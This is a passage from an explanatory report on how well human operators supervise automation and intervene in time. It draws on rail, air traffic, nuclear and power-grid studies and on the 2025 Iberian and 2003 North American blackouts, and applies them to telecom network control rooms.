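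Practice may do little to reduce complacency or bias, but it can preserve the skills operators need to take over. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to handle cases the instructions don't cover.

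The need for training on simulated failures grows as the automation improves. If an operator has to take over from the software once every three years, an afternoon with four simulated failures gives her as many takeovers as 12 years of ordinary work.

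## What studies of working control rooms found

Much of the evidence that people supervise automation badly comes from students, or from test participants with nothing at stake. Control-room staff have years of practice and answer for their mistakes. They might watch automation more carefully than students do, or they might check it less because it has worked well for years. A few researchers have tested such staff on realistic simulators. Most found that automation makes routine work easier, but researchers dispute whether it makes professionals worse at handling failures.

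### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

A rail signaller authorises trains to move and decides their order through junctions. A safety mechanism called an interlocking prevents the signaller from sending two trains into the same section of track, so a poor decision usually causes a delay rather than a collision. Interlockings are an early example of a preset limit. British railways have had mechanical ones since the nineteenth century, long before software began to choose routes.

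Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, compared three ways of signalling trains, all common in Britain. In the manual condition, the signaller set a route for every train. In the middle condition, trains followed preset paths automatically, and the signaller stepped in when a train needed a different one. In the most automated condition, software called Automatic Route Setting chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains.

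Six signallers from a large London signal box took part, each with at least five years' experience there. They spent 30 minutes in each condition on a training simulator of the area they normally controlled. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, while the simulator scored the service against the timetable and an observer recorded what they did.

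| Average result | Manual | Preset paths | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (1–9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure (1–9) | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Timetable score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Seconds spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 | 236 | 365 |
| Seconds spent using the controls, per 15 minutes | 389 | 185 | 108 |

Signallers reported less workload with each step up in automation, even during the disruption. Their workload with Automatic Route Setting after the platform closed was lower than their workload before the closure when they set every route by hand. However, the closure raised workload most in the most automated condition, by 1.9 points compared with about 1.1 in the other two, because signallers suddenly had to route trains that the software had been handling.

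In earlier research by the same group, signallers had said that automation did not reduce their workload during disruption. The experiment suggests that it does, although the researchers deliberately chose a simple disruption. Many real disruptions require signallers to hold long telephone conversations and apply special rules, which the software cannot do for them.

Balfe and colleagues did not report standard effect sizes, but their statistics allow a calculation. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for, after setting aside stable differences between participants and the effects of other factors in the analysis. It follows from the F statistic and its two degrees of freedom:

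partial η² = (F × df₁) ÷ (F × df₁ + df₂)

For workload, F was 31.9 with 2 and 10 degrees of freedom, so the share is 63.8 ÷ 73.8, or about 0.86. For the timetable score, it is about 0.70. Both effects are very large, but estimates from six people are imprecise and often too high. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their study had low statistical power.

Moving from manual work to preset paths produced about 70% of the improvement in the timetable score. The further gain from Automatic Route Setting was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with preset paths than with Automatic Route Setting. The most automated condition did make the signallers' scores more alike. A network company might therefore get much of the benefit from simple automation, which is also easier for its operators to understand.

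### What signallers did while the software worked

In earlier observations of signallers at work, the group had noticed that they alternated between sitting upright and sitting back in their chairs, which it called active and passive monitoring. Signallers intervened more often when upright, and sat back when the workstation was less demanding.

The experiment found the same connection. Signallers hardly ever sat back when they set routes by hand, but they did so about 40% of the time with Automatic Route Setting. This time varied widely, with a mean of 365 seconds and a standard deviation of 273 seconds. After the platform closed, signallers using the software sat up, and their active monitoring rose to about the same level as in the other conditions.

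Balfe and colleagues regard passive monitoring as a useful way for signallers to save effort while keeping some awareness of the trains. That interpretation is reasonable, but a signaller's posture doesn't show what they would notice. The researcher announced the closure, so no signaller had to discover it. The experiment therefore shows that experts become more attentive once they know about a problem, but not whether a signaller who was sitting back would have spotted a badly chosen route.

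The study also cannot show how well signallers recovered from the software's mistakes. Automatic Route Setting is unreliable during disruption because its algorithms do not cover every circumstance, but the researchers could not measure how often it was wrong. The simulator gave only one score for the whole half hour, so they could not separate performance before the closure from performance after it.

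The signallers' use of "reminders" is more informative about overrides. A reminder is a marker that a signaller places on a signal or other infrastructure to prevent its use. All three conditions required reminders to protect the closed platform, but signallers spent about 14 seconds applying them with Automatic Route Setting and two or three seconds in the other conditions. With Automatic Route Setting, they also used this safety device to steer the software, since blocking one route could force it to choose another while it continued to handle trains elsewhere.

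Telecom network operators could use a similar control. In the base-station example, an operator who learns that a crew is on one mast needs a quick way to forbid changes there without stopping the loop that is restoring coverage to the suburb. The signallers' behaviour suggests that experienced staff may improvise such a control if designers do not provide one.

### Air traffic controllers and imperfect warnings

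Air traffic controllers have to notice when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman worked with experienced controllers to test software that detects these conflicts. According to Balfe and colleagues, the software improved the controllers' performance only when it identified every conflict correctly.

Jamieson and Skraaning's presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, summarises the same experiment differently. It compares studies of professionals and enters a zero for this one on all six measures, including routine performance, performance after a return to manual control, workload and situation awareness. By this account, more automation produced no consistent change in either direction. The two summaries differ on whether perfect software helped, but neither reports a benefit from imperfect software.

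This is a problem for the claim that a person and an imperfect machine will do better together than either alone. If operators have to check every warning and also search for conflicts that the software missed, they may save no work. Imperfect software can still be useful, however. Balfe and colleagues cite a review which estimated that automation is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. A particular network's threshold would depend on how quickly operators can check a warning and how much harm a missed fault would cause.

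### A nuclear experiment without the expected trade-off

The 2014 meta-analysis linked more automation to better routine work and worse recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenges it most directly. The study used licensed nuclear operating crews and a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole power plant.

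The crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task and can carry out some of them. They worked at four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. In the first part of each scenario, they tested the valves that release excess pressure from the reactor system. One valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to block it. Later, a new disturbance and then a reactor shutdown brought the pressure-relief system back into use. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while handling the new problem.

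Jamieson and Skraaning found that more automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, with an effect size of 0.30. These results did not fit the lumberjack effect, under which crews with more automation should have recovered worse and known less about the state of the plant.

The crews' opinions did fit the lumberjack effect. As automation increased, the crews said it was harder to cooperate with it and to stay involved in the procedure. Either they sensed a weakness that did not show up in the performance measures, or they disliked an unfamiliar system that did them no harm. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to measured performance, since people can misjudge how well they work with a machine.

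### The dispute over what had failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. Several of them had conducted the 2014 meta-analysis. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that recommends a wrong step or stops working. In the nuclear experiment, a valve failed but the automation did not, so it is unsurprising that more automation did not worsen the crew's performance.

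One answer to this objection is that the stuck valve did affect the automation. The next step in the procedure required the valve to be closed, so the procedure system could not continue. From the crew's point of view, the automation had stopped being useful, whatever the cause.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that trained crews can cope when automation visibly stops and leaves them with a problem. As Wickens and colleagues point out, it did not test errors that the automation reports as successes, which are more worrying for a network company that relies on supervision.

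They also disputed the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, just as a telecom operator might know that transmit power matters without knowing that the loop had just doubled it. The measure may therefore have reflected general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state.

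Jamieson and Skraaning had a practical reason for choosing their measure of awareness. A common alternative is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators about current values, which interrupts the work that researchers want to observe. No measure has become an accepted standard for process control. However, their measure provides only weak support for the claim that automation improved awareness, and researchers still need to confirm the finding by asking operators what the plant was actually doing.

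Wickens and colleagues also said that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (statistical power of 0.94). This largely answers the objection about sample size, but more data about stuck valves cannot show how crews respond when the automation itself gives bad advice.

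The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. This is a smaller weakness because the dispute is about recovery.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for real workplaces, while Jamieson and Skraaning continued to warn designers not to assume that the lumberjack effect applies there. These positions are compatible in practice. A company has no good basis for predicting how much worse its operators will get at recovery with each increase in automation, and it can't treat the nuclear result as proof that they will notice when the automation is wrong.

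### Other nuclear experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed older experiments from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. One took place in 2002 at a simulator of the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The presentation lists the participants as licensed operators in its comparison of expert studies, but elsewhere describes most of them as engineers. The participants also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the experiment is weaker evidence about operating crews than the comparison implies.

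In a 2009 experiment, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators helped when something failed. Researchers searched performance data, recordings, interviews and an expert observer's judgements for signs that operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases, but after specialists examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This is encouraging for supervision, especially because the operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant. But the study was exploratory, and its displays, staffing arrangements and scenarios varied, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of automation.

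A 1998 experiment raises doubts about whether anyone can reliably grade automation in complex work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce those classifications from records of what the automatic devices and operators had done. They counted actions, added up how long each device was active, and subtracted manual work from automatic work. None of the calculations matched the experts' classifications, and different formulas could produce almost any ranking.

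The same difficulty could affect telecom autonomy levels. Suppose software in one network handles 95% of faults, all of them minor, while software in another handles 60%, including the most serious. The first network automates a larger share of its faults, but the second may be more automated when decisions are weighted by importance. A study comparing "level 3" with "level 4" control rooms therefore needs to record which decisions the software makes in each.

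### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Many designers hope that operators will supervise automation better if it is transparent, meaning that they can see its goals, actions and effects. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested this idea with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators.

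The first two experiments concerned devices that automate individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that regulate temperature or pressure, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in a fixed order. Crews performed better when displays showed what these devices were doing.

In the third experiment, software took over carrying out procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. This automation behaved more like an agent because it worked through a series of actions to complete a task. The researchers did not find the same benefit in this experiment.

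The difference may come from how much an operator has to understand. A display can show in one line that a controller is opening a valve because pressure is too high. To judge an agent working through a procedure, the operator may need to know which step it has reached, why it chose that step and whether its earlier conclusions were correct. A longer display gives her more to read when she has little time. The three experiments did not isolate this cause, so it is one possible explanation.

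For a network company, the result supports simple displays of specific changes, such as "power at this mast has doubled in the past minute". It gives less support to the idea that operators can supervise a language-model agent by reading an account of its reasoning. The browser-agent studies described earlier support the same conclusion.

*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes plans for experiments that come closer to the missing test. The experiments would study "systemic" failures, in which automation may work as designed but produce a dangerous result because of faulty sensors, hidden equipment failures or conflicts with other automation. Skraaning cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which automation acted on unreliable input and pilots could not control it.

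In the planned nuclear scenarios, automation pursues its goal but does not detect a failure elsewhere in the plant, and its corrections can hide that failure from the operator. Automatic systems may also work against each other, like the energy-saving and capacity loops in the earlier telecom example. The experiments test operators individually on a simulator of a small modular reactor. They should give more direct evidence than the stuck-valve experiment about whether operators notice misleading automation, although the results may not apply to crews whose members check one another.

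### A grid engineer who ignored the recommendations

Power-grid operators regularly carry out contingency analysis, in which they check what would happen if any single piece of equipment failed. If losing one power line would overload another, they look for a way to prevent the overload, such as changing how much electricity different power stations produce. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, tested an AI tool called ACAT that recommends such actions.

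The pilot took place in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory. It had one participant, a power-systems research engineer who had worked for several power companies. He solved each of six scenarios twice, on different days, once with the tool and once without it.

Such a problem often has no single correct solution, so the researchers needed several ways to judge his performance. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), a longer paper about the pilot, explains the scoring. The measures include completion time, an "action penalty" for how much the person changes the grid, and a "system penalty" for how far equipment remains outside its operating limits. Switching off half a region could remove every overload but would result in a high action penalty. Network companies could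 use similar scores to test operators on faults with several reasonable remedies.

The engineer was slightly faster without ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. His heart rate suggested that the tool slightly increased his mental effort early in the task. He often ignored its recommendations and gave it low ratings for the qualities that make a system trustworthy, with averages from 1.7 to 2.3 on a five-point scale.

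He had good reasons for caution. ACAT was an early prototype, and some of its recommendations conflicted with normal operating practice. It also identified parts of the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before acting on it.

His behaviour was the opposite of automation bias. A company that requires human approval for an AI system's recommendations could have the same problem if reviewers reject or ignore good proposals because checking them takes more effort than solving the problem themselves. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also improve the tool's performance. But one research engineer's behaviour cannot show how common distrust is among working operators, and the lack of a performance difference is little evidence about the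 effect of good recommendations when a person follows them.

### Inexperience, fatigue and a changing grid

Simulator experiments usually study rested participants for an hour or two, but real shifts are longer, and staff may already be tired when they have to intervene. Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022), in *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, asked 20 power-grid operators about conditions that could contribute to mistakes. The most common answers were inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue.

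These answers suggest that operators have more to do than watch a screen. If they are already overloaded, automating routine tasks could give them more time to think. It could also make inexperience worse, because new staff would get less practice at those tasks. The survey records operators' beliefs about their work and does not measure how often any of these conditions led to an error.

In *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) used interviews and a questionnaire to study how work is changing in power-system control rooms, particularly those that run national transmission grids. Wind and solar power have made electricity supply more variable, and staff said their work had moved from monitoring towards taking action. They expected automation to make the work more passive again, which could cause difficulties when the automated systems fail.

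Changes in the Nordic electricity market help explain why operators still want more automation. The market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, so each day will have 96 periods instead of 24. Staff have mostly used the telephone to call up one type of reserve power that keeps the grid in balance, and software is taking over that task. An operator who had to make four times as many calls could easily become a bottleneck.

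Operators also doubted whether new tools would work, partly because of their experience with earlier ones. Svensson recommends recurrent training so that operators can still run the grid manually when systems fail. This recommendation agrees with Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, but it rests on what staff and other experts expect. Researchers would need to test manual performance repeatedly, before and after the automation arrives, to show whether those skills decline.

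### Trials of AI assistants on simulated networks

The European project AI4REALNET, whose supervision display appeared earlier, could provide some of the missing evidence. AI4REALNET (2026) describes a power-grid assistant that combines a simulated grid with AI agents, an alarm function and an operator interface. CORDIS reports that the project has also upgraded simulators for railways and air traffic and demonstrated its framework in all three fields.

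Such demonstrations show that the software can work with different kinds of network, but not whether operators who use it notice more errors or make better decisions than those who do not. The project continues until 31 March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*, and its simulators would allow a controlled comparison. Researchers could give operators the same series of faults with and without the assistant, include some wrong recommendations, and record which ones the operators reject.

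### Applying the results to telecom and cloud networks

None of these experiments took place in a telecom or cloud control room, so their results apply there only in part. Signallers and nuclear operators supervise a physical process they have studied for years. A telecom operator may supervise equipment from several suppliers whose software changes every few months. She may also have to watch thousands of automated changes in a shift, whereas a signaller can follow individual trains. Both differences could make the automation's errors harder to notice. But telecom operators can often reverse a bad setting remotely, while a signaller cannot easily turn back a train that has taken the wrong route.

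A network company could adapt the rail and nuclear methods to find out. It would need a simulated network and crews who normally work together. Some crews would approve the software's proposals, others would supervise it while it acted, and a third group would make the changes themselves. In the first two groups, the software would make a plausible mistake and report success. The researcher in the rail experiment announced the problem, but here the crews would have to notice it themselves. The company would record separately whether a crew noticed the mistake, how long this took and how well the crew repaired the damage.

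The main obstacle is the number of crews, because an error can surprise each crew only once. Afterwards, its members know what kind of test they are in. Planting faults during ordinary work can provide more observations, but these measure how people perform when they know that tests occur. To study the first surprise, researchers have to compare different crews.

Suppose that 80% of crews would notice the error with little automation, but only 50% with a lot. By a standard calculation, researchers would need nearly 40 crews in each group, or about 80 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With eight crews, they would expect about three out of four to notice the error in one group and two out of four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

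Few companies can spare that many people. The rail study had only six signallers because of staff shortages. Ten network companies could instead contribute eight crews each to a shared experiment, if they agreed on the faults, the scoring and a realistic simulation of equipment that all the crews know how to use.

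## Whether operators have time to act

An operator who notices an error may still be too late to correct it. Her time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which intervention no longer prevents the harm. In that time she has to detect the trouble, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry out her decision, and the network then has to respond. If T is the time budget, she succeeds only when

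t(detection) + t(diagnosis) + t(decision) + t(action) + t(response) < T

Suppose one of the two routers in the earlier city example has failed, and the other carries all the traffic. The working router has 24 gigabits per second of spare capacity, and evening traffic is growing by two gigabits per second every minute, so the router will be full in 12 minutes. The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to find the cause, two to choose a remedy and one to enter the commands. Traffic then takes two minutes to move to a backup line. The whole response takes ten minutes, so it finishes two minutes before the router would be full.

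Any one of the five steps can take up all the available time. In the earlier example of an operator who approves 30 proposals per shift, a decision took about 18 minutes on average because proposals had to queue. With that delay, approval would come six minutes after the second router had filled up. The network's response is the easiest step to forget, because an operator may feel she has dealt with a problem once she has given the order.

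### Slow cases and short budgets

Suppose the company runs ten drills of this fault with different crews, who take 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 15 and 19 minutes. The average of ten minutes is within the budget, but two of the ten crews are too late. A plan based on the average would fail in about a fifth of such faults. To cover all ten crews, the company needs a budget of more than 19 minutes, nearly twice the average.

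The time budget also varies. If traffic grows by three gigabits per second every minute after a football match, the second router fills up in eight minutes, and only three of the ten crews finish before then. Slow responses and short budgets also tend to coincide. A storm that damages several sites gives operators more alarms to sort through while customers are making more calls. The company should therefore compare its slow responses with its short budgets, because comparing averages would hide most of the failures.

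### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission network companies, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

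Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb it, which lowers the voltage. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected these reactors manually.

Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this also left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. During periods of low voltage in the oscillations, operators had to disconnect some of the shunt reactors, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. The table combines the timelines from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine.

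| Time | Event | Time left before separation from France |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant voltage variations | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| 12:03 | First oscillation begins | 30 minutes |
| 12:22 | Second oscillation ends | 11 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | 81 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnect near Granada | 24 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz | 5 seconds |
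| 12:33:17 | 928 MW begin to disconnect across several provinces | 4 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 0 |

Generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The main disconnections and the separation from France took 24 seconds. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time because manual switching took too long. Even an operator who noticed the voltage rise at 12:32:00 and completed every step in 90 seconds would have finished nine seconds after the separation.

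Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More reactors would therefore probably have helped, but the unused 42% may not have been enough. ENTSO-E names several other causes, including renewable generators that did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed and conventional power stations that absorbed less of it than they should have.

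### The minutes and days that left room for people

Earlier that day, operators recognised both oscillations and damped them within minutes, but the remedy for one problem used up some of the margin against the next.

The ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and 12:32 were probably the last in which manual switching could have made much difference. Operators could have reconnected reactors then, but by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, well within Spain's limit of 435, so their measurements gave them little reason to hurry. An operator who follows her limits can therefore lose most of the time she has to act before she has any cause for alarm, especially where, as in Spain, the limit is close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

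Another remedy, starting more conventional power stations, needed a much earlier decision. At about 12:26, Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, ordered more of them in the south to start, and it expected them to be running within an hour and a half, according to the trade publication Enlit. To have them running by 12:32, it would have had to give the order by about 11:02, half an hour after the first significant voltage variations. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* shows that those early variations stayed within the normal range. Red Eléctrica would therefore have had to act on a forecast, and an operator who gave such orders every time the voltage fluctuated would have started many power stations unnecessarily.

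Some warnings came days before the blackout. According to Strategic Energy, one of ten power stations scheduled to help control voltage became unavailable on 27 April and nobody replaced it. A speaker at the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, said that some plants that had disconnected because of high voltage on 22 April did so again in the first seconds of the blackout. Another speaker there said that companies, including the energy company Iberdrola, had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the preceding days and that morning.

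Energy companies have an interest in that version of events, since the panel also criticised generators. Red Eléctrica says it "did not fail" and that the panel attributed no breach to it. But the power-systems researcher Bialek (2026) also considers the rise in voltage "NOT unexpected". If so, engineers could have used those days to check the generators' protection settings and arrange more voltage control, which nobody could do in 24 seconds.

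### What the panel wants to automate

Power Magazine reports that the panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors instead of manual activation. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that the panel asks for detailed analysis of such situations and a common European approach "where appropriate". Both accounts treat the unused reactors as a serious weakness. The American research institute EPRI adds that Spain made little use of automatic switching, which reduced the grid's ability to respond quickly.

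The panel also recommends that generators automatically adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, where possible. It calls for better monitoring that can detect oscillations and trigger corrective action, and for emergency systems that respond to fast voltage changes.

These recommendations concern specific automatic functions, because the blackout also exposed bad ones. Spain and Portugal already had automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers does not lower excessive voltage and can raise it further, because their equipment absorbs reactive power. Automatic protection also disconnected some generators at voltages they should have withstood, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

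Automatic load shedding is designed to stop grid frequency from falling, but it can fail. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that separated from the rest of the grid with far too little generation for its demand. Load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately. A company that automates a response because people are too slow still has to test whether the automatic response is fast enough and suits the fault.

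### The North American blackout of August 2003

Operators had far longer to prevent the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a network company in Ohio. At about 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The operators received no warning of the failure and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition.

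At 15:05:41, a major power line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line failed in the same way at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. Their power shifted to smaller lines, which began to overload and fail. At 15:42, an operator told FirstEnergy's computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. This was the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer problem, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

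At 16:05:57, the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected. The task force concluded that after this, cutting off customers could no longer have prevented the cascade. The operators therefore had just over an hour to act after the first of the three major lines failed, about 150 times as long as the 24 seconds in Spain. Detection took 36 minutes of that hour, leaving 24 minutes for everything else.

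The industry's rules at the time gave a company 30 minutes to return its grid to a secure condition. Counted from the first line failure, that period would have ended at about 15:35, before the third line failed. Counted from the operator's call to the computer staff, it would have ended at 16:12, six minutes after Sammis-Star disconnected. A response within the time limit could have been early enough or too late, depending on how soon somebody noticed the trouble.

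Using a model of the grid, the task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, manually or automatically, could have averted the blackout. This was about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually affected. The finding does not mean that the operators could easily have done this in their last 24 minutes. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding in place. It could disconnect only a few groups of customers remotely and had to send staff to operate switches for the others. The amount of demand it needed to cut also grew quickly as more lines failed.

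FirstEnergy had plenty of other warnings. A neighbouring company telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Staff at a nuclear power station rang repeatedly about voltage swings. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages when two servers failed at 14:41 and 14:54, but did not tell the control room. They restarted one server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but did not ask the operators whether alarms were working again.

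Most of FirstEnergy's monitoring system was still collecting accurate data, so the operators could have checked it screen by screen if they had known that the alarms had failed. A simple test signal might have alerted them. If the alarm software had sent a message every minute to a separate device that sounded when one failed to arrive, the operators would have learned of the failure at about 14:15. That would have left 50 minutes to arrange other checks before the first of the three lines touched a tree.

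### How nuclear and process plants decide whether to rely on people

Nuclear regulators require evidence before they accept that a person will act in time. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007, gives a method for showing this. It covers actions that staff take outside the main control room during a fire, such as opening a valve by hand.

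The analyst first calculates the time available, which runs from the signal for staff to act until the harm occurs. She then estimates the time required, which includes diagnosing the problem, collecting tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. A crew has to demonstrate the action under conditions as realistic as possible. The action is feasible if the time required is less than the time available.

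An action can be feasible without being reliable. In the NRC's example, a crew that succeeds once in three attempts shows that the action is possible, but not that anyone should depend on it. An action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions. The analyst therefore has to allow extra time for difficulties that a demonstration may leave out, such as a locked door, a stiff valve, noise that drowns out instructions, or a key person being at the far end of the plant when the fire starts.

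A group of experts who met in 2004 concluded that a factor of two would reasonably cover these uncertainties, so an action that takes ten minutes in a demonstration would need 20 minutes available. The NRC includes this figure as an example of how to approach the problem and does not require it in every case. With a factor of two, the router repair would be feasible but not reliable, since it takes ten minutes on average and the operator has 12. This agrees with the invented drills, in which two of the ten crews were late.

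When an action fails the test, the plant's staff can try to shorten it, for example by dividing the work among more people or storing equipment where they will need it. If that isn't enough, they need another form of protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. A network company could similarly time a manual repair, remove avoidable delays, and automate the repair if the margin was still too small.

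Another nuclear standard, ANS-58.8, helps designers decide which safety actions they may assign to operators and which they must automate, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to calculate, validate and keep track of time limits for manual actions. The NRC notes that the 1994 edition deliberately set intervals longer than operators should normally need.

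A time limit also needs a clear starting point. In comments that the NRC (2008) published on a paper about relying on manual action, a reviewer asked whether the paper's limits of 30 and 15 minutes ran from the event or from its detection. At FirstEnergy, detection came 36 minutes after the event. For a network company, it is safer to count from the event, because damage can spread before detection.

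Designers of oil refineries and chemical plants usually assume, by convention, that an operator's response to an alarm fails about one time in ten, even with enough time and clear instructions. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once every two years and the alarm is the only protection. The operator then fails to stop it about once in 20 years. If that is too often, the company adds automatic protection. A shutdown system that fails one time in 100, independently of the operator, would reduce the frequency to once in 2,000 years. But if the alarm and the shutdown system depended on the same faulty sensor, they could fail together, and the true frequency would be much higher than calculated.

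None of these methods gives precise predictions for a rare emergency. An early nuclear study held by the NRC found virtually no objective data on how operators behave in severe accidents. Serious accidents were rare, most urgent safety actions were already automatic, and behaviour under such stress was very hard to measure. The same is probably true of major network failures, so a company's estimates will depend heavily on drills and a generous margin.

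### Automatic action that holds the situation

A company can gain time by slowing the harm or by shortening the operator's work. In the router example, software could slow the harm by postponing large app updates until night. If that cut the growth in traffic from two gigabits per second every minute to one, the second router would last 24 minutes instead of 12. All ten crews would then finish in time, and the margin would exceed the factor of two in the NRC's illustration. Postponing the updates would be easy to reverse and would do little harm if the alarm were false.

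The best evidence for such holding actions comes from the 2003 blackout, where the task force's model indicates that shedding a small share of demand would have been enough. But a holding action gains no time if it addresses the wrong danger, as the Iberian load shedding showed. Power Magazine reports a similar finding about inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating machines to resist changes in speed. Inertia slows changes in frequency and can give other controls longer to work, but in the panel's simulations even more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

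A holding action can also hide the fault, as Bainbridge warned, so the operator's display should show that the action is running and how long it is likely to last.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Operators can avoid most of the time spent on diagnosis and decision if they agree beforehand on how to respond to a particular sign. Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, RTE, have a joint procedure for oscillations. One of its main measures is to switch a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed level of power. Red Eléctrica (2025) says this has been highly effective over the years, and ENTSO-E confirms that measures under the procedure damped the oscillations on 28 April. Operators in the two control rooms did not have to negotiate a remedy while the grid was unstable.

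The same case shows a limitation of agreed triggers. The procedure dealt with the oscillations but contributed to the rise in voltage. A better procedure might end with a second instruction, such as to check the voltage and reconnect the reactors within five minutes. Somebody would have to work out such side effects in advance, probably with simulations, because an operator has little time to do so during an oscillation.

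Nuclear plants use a similar idea, which the NRC calls preventive actions. When staff detect and locate a fire, they immediately carry out a list of actions to protect essential equipment, even if nothing else has failed yet, so they do not have to diagnose each failure as it occurs. A telecom company might likewise move traffic away from a site under a flood warning before the water reaches the equipment. It would sometimes move traffic unnecessarily, so this works best for actions that do little harm if the danger does not arrive.

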